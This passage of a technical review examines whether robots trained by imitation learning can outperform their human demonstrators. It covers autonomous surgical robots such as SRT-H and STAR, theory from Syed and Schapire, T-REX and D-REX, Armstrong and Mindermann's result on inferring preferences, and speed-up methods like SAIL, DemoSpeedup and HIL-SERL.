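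*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how SRT-H works. SRT-H's developers recorded about 17 hours of demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders and trained two networks on them. Every three seconds, a planning network uses recent camera images to select an instruction in plain English, such as to place the next clip or move the right arm to the right. The second network converts the instruction and the current images into about two seconds of movement.

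The team also trained the robot to recover from small errors, which can compound when a robot learns by imitation. Axel Krieger, who led the work, said in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that they started some demonstrations with the clipper or cutter slightly out of line so that the robot would learn to correct itself. If it missed the artery on the first try, it could detect the miss and try again.

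Eight successes out of eight are impressive for a 17-step procedure, but a robot that fails on 31 percent of gallbladders would still have about a 5 percent chance of the same result ($0.69^8$). Surgeons also have to deal with bleeding and tissue that moves as the patient breathes, neither of which occurred in SRT-H's trials.

In a small comparison with one expert surgeon, the robot was nearly 41 percent slower, but it moved its instruments more smoothly and over a shorter distance. Krieger said the team had run it slowly on purpose so that they could step in if something went wrong. The robot and the surgeon used instruments altered to make the motions of clipping and cutting without doing either, so that both could work on the same tissue. This made the comparison of movements fairer but left no way to tell who would have placed the clips better.

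The robot's smoothness may partly come from its low speed. Jerk grows with the cube of speed, so if the surgeon had made the same movements but taken 1.41 times as long, their jerk would have been 36 percent as high ($1/1.41^3$). Smoothness suggests better control only if a robot's jerk is below that level, or if the robot is smoother on a measure that adjusts for duration. The shorter distance is more convincing evidence of better control, because slowing down a movement does not shorten its path.

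SRT-H comes closer than peg transfer to testing whether a robot can surpass its teachers, because it learned the procedure from people. However, it is unclear from accounts of the comparison whether the surgeon was one of the demonstrators. Krieger called the results an early indication that the robot was approaching an expert's level.

Some coverage overstated how much of the operation the robot performed, rather than its skill. New Atlas described a "complete gallbladder removal". Krieger divides the operation into three large portions, and the robot performed only the clipping and cutting. It did not separate the gallbladder from the liver or take it out. The Robot Report was more careful, writing that the robot took longer than a human surgeon and achieved comparable results.

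### A robot that follows the surgeon's thread

When a surgeon closes a wound with a continuous thread, an assistant usually catches the loose end after each stitch and holds it taut. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a low-cost robot arm to do this. One person recorded 160 demonstrations by moving a second arm that the robot copied, and the researchers trained four types of controller on them.

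In the controlled test, a person held the thread still and the robot had to grasp it without help. Each of the four controllers made 20 attempts, and their success rates ranged from 50 to 75 percent. The best was π0, a large model that other researchers had trained on data from many kinds of robots. It succeeded 65 percent of the time with 64 demonstrations and 75 percent with 160. Most of its remaining failures were errors in judging depth, which more demonstrations do little to fix if the cameras can't clearly show how far away a thin thread is.

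The robot did better with a surgeon because the surgeon could nudge the thread a few millimetres towards the gripper, as they might for a human assistant. It correctly followed 23 of 25 stitches (92 percent) on a silicone pad, but this result partly reflects the surgeon's skill. In both failures, the surgeon had to put down an instrument to correct the robot. If each stitch independently had a 92 percent chance of success, the robot would get through a 20-stitch wound without such an interruption only 19 percent of the time ($0.92^{20}$).

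Wang and colleagues did not compare their controllers with humans or claim to have outperformed them. They also found that the controllers depended heavily on familiar surroundings. When the researchers removed the blue surgical drape around the pad and exposed the clutter of the room, a change a human assistant would hardly notice, π0's success rate fell from 75 to 50 percent, and the rates of two other controllers fell to 10 percent.

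### Stitching bowel according to a plan

The best-known claim that a robot outperformed surgeons on living tissue is about the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), which Krieger and colleagues also developed. In work published in 2022, STAR sewed together two ends of bowel in live pigs through small incisions.

STAR relied on planning instead of copying surgeons' movements. Its designers wrote the sequence of steps by hand, and markers on the tissue that glow in near-infrared light guided the robot. A neural network identified where the row of stitches should start and end, according to *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery*. A person only had to approve the plan before the robot carried it out, according to *Autonomous Robotic Surgery*.

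*The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, a review of the field, reports that in four pigs STAR placed its needle more consistently than expert surgeons, with more even spacing between stitches and a more even amount of tissue in each. This consistency matters because a gap between stitches can let the bowel leak. The robot did best on the part of the job that people can specify exactly, where a planning program should do well because it can calculate equal distances that a surgeon has to judge by eye.

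Carrying out the plan was harder. *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer* reports that STAR placed 66.28 percent of stitches correctly on the first attempt in later live tests, so about one in three needed another try. A finished row of stitches can be very even despite these retries, so a surgeon could sew less evenly than the robot and still need fewer attempts.

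### Results from 2026

Newer experiments have made more use of live animals, but the evidence that robots outperform people is still mixed. *Long-Short Term Agents for Pure-Vision Bronchoscopy Robotic Autonomy* (2026), for example, describes a robot that steers a flexible camera through the airways of the lungs. The robot needed about as many actions as clinical experts did, so its route was similarly direct. It was slower than a senior surgeon at both moving forward and steering sideways. Compared with a junior surgeon, it was slower at moving forward but faster at steering.

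The researchers suggest that the junior surgeon hesitated when choosing a direction, while the robot takes the same time to compute every action. This fixed computation time also limits the robot's speed in straight passages, where a person barely has to think. The researchers also limited the robot to one step every three seconds to protect the tissue, so part of its slowness was deliberate, as with SRT-H.

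*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) addresses a weakness of the 2010 experiment, in which people had to demonstrate through the robot. A surgeon instead operated with hand-held instruments that carried sensors, and a robot learned from the recordings how to remove the appendix. The robot completed the operation, including the cut with an electrically heated instrument, in three of four live rabbits.

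The surgeon still placed the instruments, signaled each phase of the operation with a keypress, and could take over at any moment. The robot was in control for 15 to 34 seconds in each successful case. In the fourth rabbit, safety software stopped the arm at the handover, before the learned controller had touched any tissue. The three successes show that a robot can perform a skill learned from a surgeon on a living animal, but they provide little evidence of how its work compares with the surgeon's.

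Even studies designed to compare robots with people tend to include very few people. *EndoRSI* (2026) compares a robot with one experienced and one novice operator at guiding an endoscope through windpipes from dead pigs. The helicopter and peg-transfer comparisons also had only one expert. *EndoRSI* is careful in other ways. The researchers alternated between people and different versions of the robot on the same windpipes, so that an unusually easy specimen would not favour one side. They also treated the seven attempts on each windpipe as repetitions, not as independent results.

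A system built on human expertise has outperformed human assistants more directly in camera control. During keyhole surgery, an assistant often holds the camera and has to guess what the surgeon wants to see. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* (2026) describes a system that models where experts look at each stage and moves the camera accordingly. It assisted throughout complete operations on living tissue, where it provided a better view than human assistance did and surgeons reported a lower workload. The system may have an advantage because it draws on what experts attend to, while an assistant has to work this out during the operation. If so, it could outperform the assistant without outperforming the experts it learned from.

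Camera control is also the form of autonomy that has come closest to patients. Krieger said in 2025 that the US Food and Drug Administration had recently approved a system that moves the camera by itself during surgery, and he expected automated suction and tissue holding to follow within a few years. His team planned to test SRT-H on live pigs before designing a first study in people. Most surgical robots on the market still have no autonomy, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a review from January 2026. A surgeon controls every movement of these robots' instruments, so their results in patients cannot show whether a robot operates better than a surgeon.

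## When can a learner be expected to exceed its demonstrator?

The helicopters and the surgical robot outperformed their human demonstrators partly because researchers added knowledge that the demonstrations did not contain, such as the advice that a helicopter should stay in place during a flip. Theorists have worked out what kind of knowledge is enough for a learner to outperform its demonstrator, and how poor the demonstrator has to be before the learner can be relied on to do better.

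### Knowing which direction is better

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) showed that a learner can beat its demonstrator if researchers know which features of behaviour are good and which bad, even if nobody knows how much each one matters. Abbeel and Ng's method matches the demonstrator's average on every feature, so it can do no better than that average. Syed and Schapire instead maximize the gain over the demonstrator that holds however the demonstrator weighs the features.

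They describe the problem as a game. The learner chooses a way of behaving, and an imaginary opponent chooses the weights that make the learner look as bad as possible next to the demonstrator. The weights must add up to 1 and cannot be negative, so the opponent can ignore a good feature but can't treat it as a bad one. The value of the game is

$$v^*=\max_{\psi}\ \min_{w}\ \sum_k w_k\,[\mu_k(\psi)-\mu_k(E)]$$

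where $\mu_k(\psi)$ is the learner's expected total on feature $k$ and $\mu_k(E)$ is the demonstrator's. The learner can count on a gain of $v^*$ whatever the true weights are.

Suppose we score parking from 0 to 1 for speed and for closeness to the kerb, and the driver averages 0.5 for speed and 0.6 for closeness. The controller can park quickly, scoring 0.9 for speed and 0.5 for closeness, or carefully, scoring 0.5 for speed and 0.9 for closeness. Quick parking is worse than the driver's if only closeness matters, and careful parking is no better than the driver's if only speed matters. But a controller that randomly parks quickly 37.5 percent of the time and carefully otherwise averages 0.65 for speed and 0.75 for closeness. It beats the driver by 0.15 on both, so it also leads by 0.15 on any weighted average of the two scores.

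The value of the game is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value is the same if the opponent chooses the weights first. The learner can then pick the best behaviour for those weights, which is at least as good as the demonstrator's.

The algorithm starts with equal weights on all features and computes the best behaviour for those weights. It then shifts weight towards the features on which that behaviour compares worst with the demonstrator, and repeats. The finished controller picks one of these behaviours at random for each run.

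Syed and Schapire tested this on a simulated three-lane highway. One demonstrator drove fast without regard for collisions and had 1.1 per second. Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced that rate, while Syed and Schapire's controller drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. Another demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. Syed and Schapire's controller drove at medium speed, had no collisions and stayed on the road.

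The method produced the same figures without a demonstrator, so its improvement on the reckless driver came entirely from the researchers' knowledge that speed is good and collisions are bad. If the driver was trying to hit cars, the controller was worse than the driver at achieving that goal.

Researchers who are unsure whether a feature is good or bad can list both the feature and its negative. But every gain on one is then an equal loss on the other. The opponent puts all the weight on the loss, so the value of the game falls to zero and the learner goes back to copying the demonstrator. Van den Berg and colleagues avoided this problem with their surgical robot by assuming that a faster knot is better.

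The formal guarantee can also need a lot of data. With three features, a discount factor of 0.9 and 95 percent confidence, the formula requires about 96,000 demonstrations to come within 0.3 of the guaranteed result, on a scale where the best possible total is 10. Far fewer may be enough in practice, since the formula covers the worst case. The helicopter researchers used about five flights per maneuver.

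### How bad does the demonstrator have to be?

Brown and colleagues, who defined what it means to exceed the average and the best demonstration, also proved a condition that guarantees a gain over the average. It applies to a learner that infers a reward function and then builds a controller to maximise it:

$$J(\pi^*\mid R^*)-J(\mathcal D\mid R^*)>\epsilon_\Phi+\frac{2\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

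The left side is the demonstrator's shortfall, the best possible controller's expected return minus the average return of the demonstrations. On the right, $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the feature mismatch, the largest difference in any feature's expected total between the learned controller and the best one. The reward error $\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty$ is the largest difference between the inferred and true rewards in any one situation. The absolute values of the features' weights must add up to no more than 1.

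With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward error of 0.01 and a feature mismatch of 0.3, the right side is

$$0.3+\frac{2\times0.01}{1-0.9}=0.5$$

so the demonstrator's shortfall must exceed 0.5. If a single step can earn at most 1 point, the most anyone can earn in total is 10, and 0.5 is 5 percent of that.

Dividing by $1-\gamma$ adds up the reward error over the whole run, because $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$. The factor of 2 covers the worst case, in which the inferred reward is 0.01 too low wherever the best controller goes and 0.01 too high wherever the learned controller goes. Together, the two terms limit how far the learned controller can fall below the best one. If that limit is 0.5, the learned controller must beat any demonstrator who is more than 0.5 below the best.

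A near-perfect demonstrator is harder to beat because the learner has less room for error. If the demonstrator's average return is only 0.1 below the best controller's, a feature mismatch of 0.3 rules out a guarantee that the learner will do better, even if the inferred reward is exactly right. The same reasoning applies to beating the best single demonstration, using that demonstration's return instead of the demonstrator's average. But a lucky demonstration can score higher than the best controller does on average, in which case no learner can be guaranteed to beat it.

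The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a learner can outperform a better demonstrator without meeting it. Checking the condition also requires knowing the true reward function, so it is more useful for explaining gains than for predicting them.

The theorem helps to explain the early cases because it allows the demonstrator and the learner to have different means of acting, as long as they face the same kinds of situation. The people who guided the surgical robot had to push its arms, so they moved them far more slowly than its motors could, and even a controller with sizeable errors could beat them. The helicopter pilot was an expert, but he had trouble seeing how far away the helicopter was, so he probably fell further short in holding position than in the parts of flying that he could see and feel more directly.

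### What a ranking adds

Inferring an accurate reward function from mediocre demonstrations is difficult. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning finds a reward function that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal, mistakes included, so the inferred function tends to reward those mistakes too. Too many reward functions also fit the same demonstrations. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal.

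Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, inferred a reward from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. Suppose a driver stops 40, 30 and 20 centimetres from the kerb and ranks the attempts in that order. A reward that rises as the distance shrinks explains the ranking, and it also rates 15 centimetres above 20, although nobody demonstrated 15. The ranking shows which changes are improvements, which a single demonstration can't do.

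The reward function does not specify where to stop, so it ranks 5 centimetres above 15 even if the driver wants 15.

Their method, T-REX, trains a neural network to give each situation a reward $\hat r(s)$. The predicted probability that demonstration $j$ is better than demonstration $i$ depends on the total reward of each:

$$P(\tau_i\prec\tau_j)=\frac{\exp\sum_{s\in\tau_j}\hat r(s)}{\exp\sum_{s\in\tau_i}\hat r(s)+\exp\sum_{s\in\tau_j}\hat r(s)}$$

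If the totals are 3 and 5, the formula gives the second demonstration an 88 percent chance of being the better one. Training adjusts the network to make these predictions match the ranking as closely as possible. Reinforcement learning then produces a controller that earns a high reward. Twelve demonstrations provide only 66 comparisons, so the researchers mostly trained the network on thousands of pairs of short clips, assuming that a clip from a better demonstration is usually the better clip.

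Each comparison between two demonstrations rules out the reward functions that would rank them in the opposite order. In their later paper, Brown and colleagues calculated that a randomly chosen comparison eliminates about half of the wrong reward functions that remain, so seven comparisons eliminate more than 99 percent. The calculation makes simplifying assumptions, and real comparisons probably eliminate fewer, because demonstrations of similar quality often differ in the same few ways.

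### T-REX in simulated robots and video games

The demonstrators in most T-REX experiments were partly trained programs, and the rankings came from their true scores. For three simulated robots that had to move forward as fast as possible, the researchers varied the quality of the demonstrations. The table gives the distances for the poorest and best sets of demonstrations each robot learned from.

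| Robot and demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX | Controller trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, poorest set | 12.5 | 46.9 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah, best set | 89.9 | 143.4 | 199.1 |
| Hopper, poorest set | 3.7 | 15.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper, best set | 8.0 | 15.8 | 15.9 |
| Ant, poorest set | 1.6 | 4.9 | 182.2 |
| Ant, best set | 54.6 | 7.3 | 182.2 |

In HalfCheetah, T-REX went 3.7 times as far as the best demonstration in the poorest set but only 1.6 times as far as the best demonstration in the best set, as one would expect if better demonstrators are harder to beat. T-REX failed on Ant, even though the better demonstrator there still had plenty of room for improvement, because the learned reward matched the true one less closely than it did for the other robots.

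T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari video games. Its average score was 221 in Breakout, where the best demonstration scored 32, and 587 in the racing game Enduro, where the best demonstration scored 84. In Hero, which involves finding a way through a maze, the best demonstration scored 13,235 and T-REX scored zero. T-REX's scores are averages for the best of three training runs, so they somewhat overstate its typical performance.

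T-REX sometimes scored highly without inferring the goal correctly. In Q\*bert, its learned reward predicted the true score poorly, yet the controller averaged more than 32,000 points, while the best demonstration scored 800. The controller had learned to score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which none of the demonstrations showed.

The demonstrators were also easy to beat. In Beam Rider, T-REX averaged 3,336 points, 2.5 times the score of the best demonstration it learned from, but another team's best demonstration scored 19,844. In Seaquest, T-REX scored 747 points and the other team's best demonstration scored 101,120.

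When trained on recordings of human novices, T-REX beat the best demonstration in three of five games. It scored 20,000 in Video Pinball, where the best novice scored 4,210, but zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice scored 2,600. In Ms Pacman it did worse than the average novice. However, the researchers ranked these recordings by their true scores, which a person teaching a robot at home would not have.

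A separate test of T-REX used rankings from paid online workers, who compared videos of the partly trained programs. The workers' majority choices were right for 59 to 88 percent of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX beat the best demonstration in five of eight games. In Enduro, where the choices were least accurate, the controller's average fell from 587 points to almost zero. T-REX still did well in Beam Rider, where the choices were right only 63 percent of the time, so the accuracy of a ranking does not by itself determine whether the method works.

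### Making a ranking out of noise

Brown and colleagues then removed the need for anyone to rank the demonstrations. Their method, D-REX, trains a behavioural clone and deliberately worsens it by replacing some of its actions with random ones. It ranks the resulting runs from best to worst in order of increasing noise, then passes the ranking to T-REX.

The driver who gets each of 20 steering decisions right nine times in ten shows why this can work. A clone with the same accuracy makes 2 mistakes per attempt on average. If it steers at random half the time, it makes about 11, and if it always steers at random, it makes nearly 20, assuming a random choice is almost never right. The ranking shows what gets lost as behaviour becomes more random, and the method treats this as the demonstrator's goal.

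D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, again with partly trained programs as demonstrators. It scored 973 in HalfCheetah, where the best demonstration scored 188, and 7,220 in Beam Rider, where the best scored 2,216. In Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro and Seaquest, even the controller's worst run scored higher than the best demonstration, which is strong evidence of better play. D-REX failed in Pong, where it averaged −9.5 points and its demonstrator averaged 3.7.

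Brown and colleagues also trained a controller without the demonstrations, rewarding it with one point for every moment it stayed in the game. It beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert, so a learner can surpass its demonstrator in these games without inferring anything about the demonstrator's goal. Enduro and Seaquest are better evidence for D-REX, because this controller scored 0 in Enduro and 1 in Seaquest.

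The method also used some human advice. On the Atari games, the researchers added a few runs in which the player did nothing and ranked them last. Without these runs, the controller sometimes stayed at the start screen and collected small rewards indefinitely.

Adding noise is also an unreliable way to reveal an error that all the demonstrations share. If a driver always stops too far from the kerb, the clone without added noise does too, while random steering spreads the car over many distances. The driver's usual distance is then more common in the top-ranked runs, so the method may treat it as a goal. D-REX is better suited to correcting mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next.

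Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021) raise the related objection, in *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*, that noise need not make a random or malicious demonstration worse. A driver who steers into other cars on purpose might even hit fewer of them if some random steering were added. Their method weights each recorded action, trains a controller on the weighted demonstrations, and adjusts the weights until the results fit a small number of rankings. It needs fewer human judgements than a full ranking, but it still needs some.

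### A mistake or a preference?

A driver who regularly stops 30 centimetres from the kerb may be misjudging the distance or trying to protect the tyres. If a controller trained on this driver stops at 15 centimetres, it improves on the driver in the first case but makes a mistake in the second.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that behaviour alone cannot settle such questions. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns $R$ into behaviour and includes all the person's skills, biases and habits. An observer sees only the behaviour, $\pi=p(R)$, and has to infer both $p$ and $R$ from it.

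The proof pairs an arbitrary reward function with a planner that produces exactly the behaviour the person showed, whatever reward function it is given. This pair fits the observations perfectly, so the behaviour is compatible with every possible reward function. More recordings don't help, because the proof holds even for an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation.

Such a planner is obviously contrived, and one might hope to rule it out by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this does not work. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Three absurd explanations of the driver are then about as simple as any explanation can be:

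- The driver wants nothing and would park this way regardless.
- The driver wants to make exactly these movements and does so perfectly.
- The driver wants to avoid making exactly these movements and fails every time.

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A realistic explanation also has to specify when and by how much the driver misjudges distances, and how much larger the errors are in the dark, so its program is probably longer.

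Even if we could exclude these three, a realistic explanation has a mirror image. Reverse the sign of the reward function, and replace the planner with one that does the opposite of what it would normally do with any reward function. The two reversals cancel out:

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)$$

The reversed explanation is that the driver wants the worst possible parking and is systematically bad at getting it. It predicts the same behaviour as the realistic explanation, and its program is hardly any longer.

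Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, for mostly qualitative reasons, that the realistic explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. The argument about the mirror image is stronger because it requires only a programming language that can express a reversal briefly.

Rankings have the same problem, because ranking is also a behaviour. T-REX works only if the person ranking the attempts usually prefers the better ones. If drivers misjudge distance in the same way when they watch a recording as when they park, their rankings repeat the error.

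Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that the task can be done with enough data and a few assumptions about people's planners and rewards. People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and they often agree, so they must share assumptions of this kind. The successful methods also make such assumptions. Syed and Schapire assume that collisions are bad, D-REX assumes that random actions make things worse, and the helicopter researchers assumed that a pilot's errors vary from flight to flight.

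This reply is convincing for narrow tasks, since hardly anyone would dispute that a car should not hit other cars. It is less convincing when a driver has a preference that nobody thought to mention, such as protecting the tyres. An assumption that is right for most drivers can be wrong for this one, and the recordings would not show it.

Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) instead train a controller to hedge across many reward functions that could explain the demonstrations, without trying to identify the right one. In the parking example, a controller might stop at 22 centimetres because neither kind of driver would mind that distance very much. Hedging limits the harm from a wrong guess but gives up some of the improvement that a right guess would bring.

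### Doing no worse on anything

Ziebart and colleagues train a controller to Pareto dominate every demonstration, which means doing no worse than any of them on any feature. This avoids modelling human mistakes but, like Syed and Schapire's method, requires knowing whether higher or lower values of each feature are better. Syed and Schapire, however, compare the controller with the average demonstration, which is a low standard if the demonstrations vary widely in quality.

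Beating every demonstration on every feature is often impossible, so Ziebart and colleagues measure how far a controller is from doing it. They call this *subdominance*. For feature $k$, it is

$$\big[\alpha_k\,(f_k(\text{learner})-f_k(\text{demonstration}))+1\big]_+$$

where $f_k$ is a cost, $\alpha_k$ sets how much a difference in that cost counts, and the brackets with a plus sign replace negative values with zero. The added 1 demands a margin of safety, because a controller that only just beats the demonstrations it trained on may lose to new ones.

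Suppose the driver takes 30 seconds and stops 15 centimetres out, the controller takes 12 seconds and stops 40 centimetres out, and $\alpha_k$ is 0.1 for both costs. The subdominance is zero for time and 3.5 for distance, a total of 3.5. Parking even faster would not reduce it, because a gain on one feature cannot make up for a loss on another. A controller that takes 20 seconds and stops 5 centimetres out has a subdominance of zero.

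Poor demonstrations have little influence on the result. If another driver takes 60 seconds and stops 60 centimetres out, the original controller already beats that attempt by the required margin, so the attempt need not affect training. With a method that matches averages, the same attempt would make the controller worse. The helicopter team picked out the good demonstrations by hand, but researchers using this method don't have to.

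The share of demonstrations that still influence the controller at the end of training can be used to estimate how well it will do against new ones. If 20 of 100 still have influence, the controller should on average match or outperform at least 80 percent of new demonstrations, provided that they come from the same population and some technical conditions hold.

The approach has the same difficulty with excellent demonstrators. If a driver already parks so well that nobody could be faster without stopping farther out, no controller can beat that driver on both features. *Superhuman Fairness* (2023) applies the idea outside robotics, to human decisions, which are often noisy and suboptimal. It aims to produce automated decisions that beat the human ones on both predictive performance and fairness.

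Shah and colleagues use subdominance to train a controller directly by reinforcement learning, without inferring a reward function. If the controller's run has zero subdominance against a demonstration, that demonstrator is sure to find it acceptable, as long as their standards depend only on the listed features and lower costs are always better.

Shah and colleagues' experiments show that a controller can score high without performing acceptably. In one task, a cart moves back and forth to balance a pole. T-REX scored 199, more than the best demonstration's 194, but it moved the cart much more than the demonstrators did. Its runs were only 4 percent as likely as a randomly chosen demonstration to match or beat another demonstration on every feature. The main version of Shah and colleagues' method scored 198 and was 2.6 times as likely as a demonstration to meet that standard.

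That version beat the average demonstration in all five tasks where partly trained programs supplied the demonstrations, but it beat the best one in only two. People were harder to learn from. In the lunar-lander task, non-experts using a game controller averaged 173 points, with a standard deviation of 118 and a best score of 303. The main version averaged 193, slightly above the human average but far below the best human score. The other four versions scored 6 or less, a behavioural clone scored −75, and T-REX scored −569.

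## Do today's robots outperform the people who teach them?

Some robots now do household and factory tasks two or three times as fast as the people who demonstrated them, but they often fail at tasks their teachers can do. Others have become faster and more reliable through practice, although researchers have mostly compared them with other learned controllers rather than with their teachers. The clearest victories over people come from racing drones, which learned by practising in simulation rather than from human flights.

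### Running a learned motion faster

The surgical robot of 2010 repeated a fixed path, whereas many current robots use camera images to choose their movements as they go. They usually learn this by behavioural cloning, so they inherit the pace of their demonstrations, which is often slow. In *SAIL*, Ranawaka Arachchige, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to speed up controllers trained this way without new demonstrations or practice.

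Sending the commands five times as fast works poorly because the arm falls farther behind its targets, which puts the robot in situations that never occurred in the demonstrations. Its next plan may then conflict with the one it is still carrying out, making the motion jerky.

The researchers therefore trained the clone to predict the positions the arm reached in the demonstrations, not the ones the operator commanded. The arm lags behind the commands by an amount that depends on speed. A stiffer controller then follows the predicted positions closely. SAIL also keeps each new plan consistent with the previous one, unless the arm has strayed too far for the old plan to be useful.

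SAIL slows the robot down where the demonstrated path has a complicated shape or where the gripper is about to open or close. Elsewhere it speeds the robot up, as far as the computer can keep up. If $\delta^*$ is the time between steps in the demonstrations and $c_t$ is the fraction of that time that SAIL aims for, the actual time between steps is

$$\delta_t=\max(c_t\,\delta^*,\ \delta_{\min}),\qquad \delta_{\min}>\frac{d}{H_p-H_c}$$

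where $d$ is the delay between taking a camera image and receiving a new plan, $H_p$ is the number of steps in a plan, and $H_c$ is the number that overlap with the previous plan. Suppose the demonstrations have 10 steps per second, the delay is 0.3 seconds, and each plan adds 12 new steps. If the robot spends less than 0.025 seconds on each step, it runs out of steps before the next plan arrives, so it cannot exceed four times the demonstrated speed.

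The slow passages reduce the overall gain further. If a quarter of a task has to run at the demonstrated pace and the rest runs five times as fast, the whole task runs only 2.5 times as fast.

Ranawaka Arachchige and colleagues tested SAIL on seven real tasks, with ten attempts at each. They compared it with an ordinary behavior-cloned policy, setting both to a fivefold speed-up.

| Task | SAIL's speed-up over the demonstrations | SAIL's successes out of 10 | Ordinary fast clone's successes out of 10 |
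|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cups | 1.8 | 4 | 1 |
| Wiping a board | 3.3 | 7 | 9 |
| Baking | 2.5 | 10 | 9 |
| Folding cloth | 2.2 | 3 | 1 |
| Putting fruit on a plate | 2.7 | 8 | 6 |
| Packing chicken | 2.3 | 9 | 4 |
| Serving with two arms | 2.4 | 7 | 4 |

The speed-ups compare only the robot's successful attempts with the human demonstrations, while the success rates compare the robot with another learned controller. If we assume that the operator always succeeds at the demonstrated pace and that the robot's failures take as long as its successes, the robot would complete more tasks per hour than the operator on five of the seven tasks, but only about 0.7 times as many when stacking cups or folding cloth. This estimate is generous to the robot, because someone may have to clean up after a failure. Ten attempts per task are also a small sample.

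In simulation, where the researchers also ran the clone at its original speed, going faster reduced reliability only slightly. When picking up a can, for example, SAIL was 3.2 times as fast as the demonstrations and succeeded 92 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for the clone. On a task that required precise alignment, SAIL was only 1.2 times as fast. Physics also limits speed, since the simulated robot sometimes moved so fast that it threw the can out of the workspace. SAIL did worse than the ordinary clone at wiping the board, probably because its stiff controller could not adjust to constant contact at high speed.

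### Speeding up the recordings

In *DemoSpeedup*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) edited the demonstrations before training. They wanted to shorten the careless parts of each recording and preserve the careful parts, without anyone having to label them.

They first trained an ordinary clone on the original recordings and had it propose many possible movements for each moment. When a robot hand crosses empty air, people take many different routes, so the proposals vary. Just before it grasps a pen, people all do much the same thing, and the proposals agree. The researchers measured this variation by its *entropy*. If the clone chooses among separate movements with probabilities $p_i$, the entropy in bits is

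$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Eight equally likely movements have an entropy of 3 bits, while a single certain movement has an entropy of zero. Real movements vary continuously, so Guo and colleagues estimated the entropy from samples. They then removed more of the intermediate steps where the entropy was high than where it was low, and trained a new clone on the shortened recordings.

Agreement among demonstrations is only an indirect sign that a movement needs care. If an operator always crosses empty air in the same slow way, the entropy there is low, and the method would preserve the habit, which is another form of shared error.

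On a two-armed robot, the new clones were 1.6 to 2.8 times as fast as clones trained on the original recordings. One type of clone sorted bottles in 20 seconds instead of 57, and succeeded in 31 of 40 attempts instead of 29. Over all six real tests, the success rate rose from 41 to 55 percent for that type and from 56 to 74 percent for another. These comparisons are with other learned controllers, but they are indirect evidence that the robot was also faster than the demonstrations, because a clone normally works at about the pace of the demonstrations it learned from.

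Higher speed probably improved the success rate because the robot had fewer decisions to make. With half as many steering decisions, the driver in the parking example would make no mistakes in 35 percent of attempts instead of 12 percent.

The biggest gain came when Guo and colleagues ran a conveyor belt twice as fast as in the demonstrations. The robot had to grab a moving bag, scan it and put it in a basket. The two original clones succeeded in 2 and 7 of 30 attempts, and their accelerated versions in 16 and 27. The robot could therefore work at a belt speed that the demonstrations did not cover, but the researchers did not test whether the human operators could have kept up.

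Choosing where to speed up matters mainly at high speeds. In a simulated task in which one arm hands a cube to the other, doubling the speed everywhere raised the success rate from 72 to 80 percent, about the same as DemoSpeedup's 81 percent. Tripling the speed everywhere lowered the rate to 47 percent, while DemoSpeedup ran slightly faster than that and still succeeded 81 percent of the time. The researchers had to choose how much to speed up by hand, because some operators' recordings have more slack than others.

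### Practice with a success signal

Robots can also improve by practising if they receive feedback on whether they succeeded. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that combines practice with human help.

For each task, an operator first controls the robot to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, and the researchers use camera images of these to train a program to tell success from failure. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations. The robot next practises by reinforcement learning and earns a reward only when the program detects a success. If it gets stuck or is about to do something bad, the operator takes over briefly with a hand-held controller. The robot learns from equal amounts of human data and its own experience.

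Although the robot is rewarded only for success, the reward also favours speed because a discount factor makes later rewards worth less. The average time for inserting a memory card into a computer fell from 8.3 seconds to 4.8 after the switch from imitation to reinforcement learning. If the discount factor is 0.99 and the robot takes 10 steps per second, a success after 8.3 seconds is worth 0.43, while one after 4.8 seconds is worth 0.62.

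| Task | Success by imitation | Success with HIL-SERL | Time by imitation | Time with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Fitting the top of a shelf | 35% | 100% | 8.9 s | 2.4 s |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Handing over an object | 79% | 100% | 16.1 s | 13.6 s |
| Fitting a timing belt | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |

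HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 trials on each of these tasks and on seven others, which is strong evidence of reliability. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and the timing belt took 6.

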